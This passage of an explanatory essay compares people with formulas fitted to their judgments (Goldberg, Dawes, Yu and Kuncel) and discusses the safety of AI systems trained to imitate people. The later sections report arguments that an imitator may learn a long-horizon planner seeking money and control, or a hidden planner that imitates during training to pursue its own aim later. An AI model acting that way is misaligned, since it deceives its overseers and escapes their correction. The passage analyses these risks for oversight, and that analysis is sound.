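- the consistency of the judge, between the judge's formula and the judge's actual judgments (say 0.75).

The judge's validity (the correlation between the judgments and the outcome) is the product of the three, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42. The formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so its consistency is 1 and its validity is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A copy that picks its answers at random, in the proportions it predicts for the judge, would reintroduce the inconsistency and lose this gain.

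A judge may depart from the formula because they notice a telling combination of scores, or something that isn't in the scores at all. The simple form treats every departure as error, so the full equation adds C × √(1 − 0.7²) × √(1 − 0.75²), or about 0.47 × C, where C is the correlation between the part of the judgments that one weighted sum misses and the part of the outcome that the other misses. The judge in the example beats the formula only if C is above 0.30. Across all of Goldberg's patients, C averaged 0.08. In one of the seven groups of patients it averaged 0.19, and there the psychologists were more accurate than their formulas (0.20 against 0.13).

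### The formula keeps the judge's biases

Removing a judge's inconsistency does not correct a bias in the judge's weights. Suppose two uncorrelated test scores with the same spread predict an outcome equally well, but a judge gives one seven times the weight of the other. The correlation between the judge's weighted sum and the correct, equally weighted sum is (7 + 1) / (√2 × √50) = 0.8. A formula fitted to the judge also uses weights of 7 and 1, so if predictions from equal weights would correlate 0.70 with the outcome, the formula's predictions correlate 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56.

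The psychologists in Goldberg's study lost more accuracy by weighting the scores poorly than by applying their weights inconsistently. The best weighted sum of the 11 scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnoses, while the formulas fitted to each psychologist's ratings averaged 0.31. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, because averaging partly cancels random errors but doesn't remove a bias they all have. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that a formula fitted to several judges will reproduce any misconception they share.

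Later evidence also casts doubt on how much of the judges' skill the formulas had captured. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared those formulas with ones whose weights did not come from any judge. The random weights in the table always had the right sign, so a higher test score, for example, never counted against a student. The table shows correlations with the actual outcome.

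| What the judges predicted | Judges | Their formulas | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

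Equal weights beat the judges' formulas in all five rows, and random weights roughly matched or beat the formulas in four. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to look at and knowing whether it should raise or lower a prediction, but bad at combining it.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found much the same in hiring. Psychologists had rated 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities, such as leadership, and then given each an overall rating. In three samples, the overall ratings correlated 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13 with later job performance. Combining the seven ratings with random positive weights, the same for every candidate, gave average correlations of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24. Drawing new random weights for each candidate lowered the averages to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12. In the second and third samples, the psychologists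 therefore predicted performance about as well as weights drawn at random for each candidate.

A copy can therefore beat the person without having learned how the person weighs things. An analyst should also compare the copy with a model that uses equal weights, which needs no training.

Formulas don't always predict better than the people they copy. Dawes describes a study in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies correctly 74 percent of the time and their formulas 72 percent. Goldberg reversed that result by rescaling the financial ratios before fitting the formulas. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper covering 259 tasks, reports an average validity of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for their formulas. The formulas had less of an advantage when the judges were experienced or had to find the relevant information themselves. These averages may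 overstate the formulas' validity because they don't come from tests on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also criticises earlier reviews for failing to correct for problems such as measurement error.

All these comparisons also need an outcome, such as a later diagnosis, that shows who was right. There is no such outcome when a copy picks an apartment for a woman. Her choices may vary from day to day because she is careless, or because what she wants has changed. A copy that removes this variation helps her if she was careless, but overrides her wishes if they have changed.

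### When an AI system imitates a person imperfectly

Researchers train many AI systems to imitate people. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the images, and translation systems copy human translators. Imitation also seems to offer a simple guarantee of safety, because an AI system that does only what its user would do won't try to seize power unless the user would.

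Arbital's *Against mimicry*, from Christiano's blog on AI control, explains why a real copy doesn't provide this guarantee. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds on 95 percent of attempts and knocks them over on the other 5 percent. A robot learning by imitation needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does.

A robot that always stacks the blocks slowly never does what the person does, while one that always knocks them over matches 5 percent of the person's attempts. By many natural measures of similarity, the best imitation is therefore to fail every time. But the user wants a slow, successful stack, which the person never produced. The two robots would score the same on the log loss from earlier sections, because both give the person's quick stack a probability of zero.

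A copy that only picks between options can usually make every choice the person can, but it may lack information that the person has. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients with identical files and keeps 5 of them in hospital because they look grey. A copy that reads only the files can match her decisions 95 percent of the time by sending everyone home, including the 5 patients she was worried about. A good copy would at least give each patient a 5 percent chance of being kept in, but it couldn't tell which 5 she would keep. An analyst who saw only the files might mistake her best judgments for inconsistency.

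One response in *Against mimicry* is to train the system to maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A slow stack could then score well. But the system may find ways to score highly that the rater never intended, a risk that imitation was meant to avoid.

### Could imitation produce a dangerous planner?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019), who is not the Krueger of the six-gamble experiment, worries instead that the copy may have different aims from the person. People plan, so a flexible model trained to imitate them will probably learn to plan too. It is unlikely to learn exactly the same planning process, and a slight difference may change its aims. For instance, a person may consider only the near future, while the copy learns to plan without a time limit.

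Suppose a manager looks only 12 months ahead and considers projects that each earn $1,000 a month. He accepts those that cost less than $12,000. If every project in his record cost less than $10,000, a planner with no time limit would have made the same choices. But the manager would refuse a project that costs $1 million, while the planner would accept it because it pays for itself after about 83 years.

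A planner that looks far enough ahead may also discover that money and control help with almost any aim, so Krueger thinks such a mistake could be dangerous. He is quite uncertain how much it matters, noting that errors in imitation may be harmless and that developers could restrict the model so that it can't learn to plan this way.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to this argument and five others in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they did. An imitator that gained such control and let humanity die out would be easy to distinguish from a human. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, they conclude that it probably won't cause human extinction.

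They reply to Krueger that training has to account for all the data. A model in which people plan like people in most situations and perfectly in a few is more complicated than one in which they always plan like people. If a small change would make the model predict people better, training will probably make it. In the manager's case, a single refusal of a $15,000 project would be evidence against modeling the manager as a planner with no time limit.

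That works only if the record contains such a refusal. If a copy is trained only on the manager's choices, its data may not include one, and "no time limit" may be the simpler rule. A copy that starts from a language model has also learned from many other people's writing, and their plans usually have limits, which strengthens Cohen and Hutter's reply. A network could still learn to plan before it learns how narrowly people plan, so it matters how far training has gone when someone starts using it.

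Cohen and Hutter also consider a hidden planner that imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own aim afterwards. During training, its only useful work would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people, so they expect training to replace it with something simpler. They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built.

Their premises are more likely to hold for whether a copy would cause human extinction than for whether it may act for someone. Nobody has ever controlled humanity, but nobody has had the opportunities of a widely used copy either. A company could run a thousand copies of the manager at once, and his record doesn't show how he would use that much power. Very few people would accept extinction, but many would take risks with someone else's savings, so a faithful copy of a reckless trader could ruin its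 client without endangering humanity.

The argument also covers only systems trained to imitate. Cohen and Hutter contrast these with reinforcement learning agents, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible, and they do consider agents that plan over the long term dangerous. Developers post-train assistants for goals other than imitation, so we can't assume the conclusion applies to them.

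### Rare situations that are missing from the record

The premise that an advanced imitator will imitate people well is hardest to check in rare, high-stakes situations. Suppose a copy makes 3,000 test decisions without a serious failure. Its true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, because a copy with that rate would pass all 3,000 tests about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, a service that used the copy for a million decisions a year would have about 1,000 serious failures. Even this estimate holds only if the service's decisions involve the same mix of situations as the tests.

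*When can a mimic surprise you* argues that someone who can forecast an imitator's training data can also forecast its behaviour. That is reassuring for familiar cases, but if the record has no cases like the new one, an observer may know what the person would do and still not know what the copy will do. The copy of the manager could match every choice in his record and still accept the $1 million project.

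People can predict better than a formula when they know a decisive, unusual fact that it leaves out. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Tuesday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Monday will make a better prediction. Psychologists call such facts "broken-leg" cues. Yu and Kuncel point out that these cues are rare by definition and that people tend to see them too often, so on average a formula still predicts better.

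A copy can be more accurate than the person on average and still lose more money. If it avoids 30 mistakes that would have cost $100 each but makes one extra mistake that costs $10,000, it loses $7,000 more than the person would. An analyst should therefore weight errors by their cost and separately examine the cases where a mistake would be worst.

To get evidence about situations that haven't occurred, the analyst can describe some to the person and compare her answers with the copy's, although what she says about an emergency may differ from what she would do in one. The analyst can also train several copies on the same record and have them hand over any case on which they disagree. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut. Tests that removed Centaur's instructions show how well a copy can score without information that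 should matter.

### What an explanation adds

Goldberg's formulas did not explain how the psychologists thought, but anyone could read the formulas and see how they worked. A large network does not explain how the person thinks, and its own workings cannot be read that way either. Someone who wants to understand the person needs an explanation of the person's thinking, but an overseer may only need to know how the copy decides.

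Suppose the judge with weights of 7 and 1 has been deciding which students get a scholarship. An overseer who reads the formula can see where the bias is, change the weights to 1 and 1, and raise the validity from 0.56 to 0.70 without changing the rest of the formula. The overseer could train a network further on corrected examples, but the same parameters may affect other decisions, so someone would have to test those again. In this example, the students' later results show which weights are better. When the bias concerns what a person wants, the overseer also needs a normative assumption, because of the theorem on wants and planners.

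An explanation can also reveal a failure before it happens. If the overseer of the manager's copy knows that the copy plans without a time limit, she can predict that it will accept the $1 million project. Without that knowledge, she has to think of a test that would expose the failure.

A student who is refused a scholarship needs a reason she can dispute. If she can see that one score counted seven times as much as the other, she can check whether that score is correct and ask what justifies the weight. If the copy is a network, she could ask for the decision to be repeated with one score changed. That would show whether the score affected her result, but not whether the copy treats other students the same way.

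All of this requires that the stated rule actually produce the decisions. An analyst can fit a weighted sum to a network's choices, but the sum is another of Hoffman's paramorphic representations, and the student might argue her appeal against weights that the network never used. A false explanation may be worse than none if it stops people from checking. The overseer can test the rule by changing an input that the rule treats as decisive and seeing whether the network's decision changes. If the rule is about as accurate as the network, the overseer can instead replace the network with the rule.

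Yu and Kuncel also suggest showing a judge the weights in a formula fitted to her judgments. If she sees that she gives one score seven times the weight of another, she can decide whether she means to, and she remains responsible for the decision.

### When tested reliability is enough

For many tasks, asking for an explanation would be excessive. We rely on coworkers who can't correctly say how they decided, like many participants in the studies by Morris and colleagues. We trust these coworkers partly because we have seen their results and can step in if something goes wrong.

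Suppose a copy sorts a woman's 1,000 monthly emails into folders and gets 2 percent of them wrong. If she reads every folder anyway and needs half a minute to deal with each mistake, she spends 10 minutes a month on mistakes. Sorting the emails herself at 5 seconds each would take 83 minutes. She has little need to know why the copy misfiles an email, because the task is narrow, and she notices each error quickly and can undo it.

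Rejecting a copy because it is unexplained or makes silly mistakes can also reduce accuracy. Dawes recounts that a veterans' hospital stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no judge who had done better. Staff could correct such errors and keep the formula for the other patients, but the hospital would need to record the corrections to see whether they improve the diagnoses.

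A good track record is a weaker reason to rely on a copy when errors stay hidden. A bank that uses a copy to refuse loans won't find out which of the refused applicants would have repaid, just as bail and medical records lack some outcomes. People can also stop checking a copy because it has done well for a long time. The woman might stop opening one of her folders, and a misfiled email could then do her much more harm than wasting half a minute.

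The evidence for a copy should therefore depend on how much harm an error could do and how soon someone would notice it.

| Use of the copy | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| Suggesting options for the person to review | It predicts her later choices better than equal weights and better than the same model without her record. A sample of the options it left out contains few that she would have wanted. |
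| Acting alone in small matters that she can undo | It has a low error rate on the same task and behaves like her when it makes whole sequences of choices. She continues to check a sample. |
| Replacing an expert when outcomes later show who was right | On new cases, its errors cost less than those of the expert, equal weights and a formula fitted to the outcomes. |
| Correcting one of her biases | She accepts the standard that makes it a bias. Tests show which rule produces it, and her other choices stay the same after the correction. |
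| Deciding about other people, as in hiring | The stated rule really produces the decisions, and tests against a stated standard find no serious bias. The people affected can appeal to a person. |
| Acting for her in a rare or irreversible decision | An explanation fitted to her other choices has correctly predicted her answers in similar cases. She confirms the decision herself if she can. |
| Giving an AI imitator broad powers | Its developers can show how they trained it and what limits its actions. It chooses as people do in tests where a planner without limits would choose differently. A good record on ordinary tasks is not enough. |
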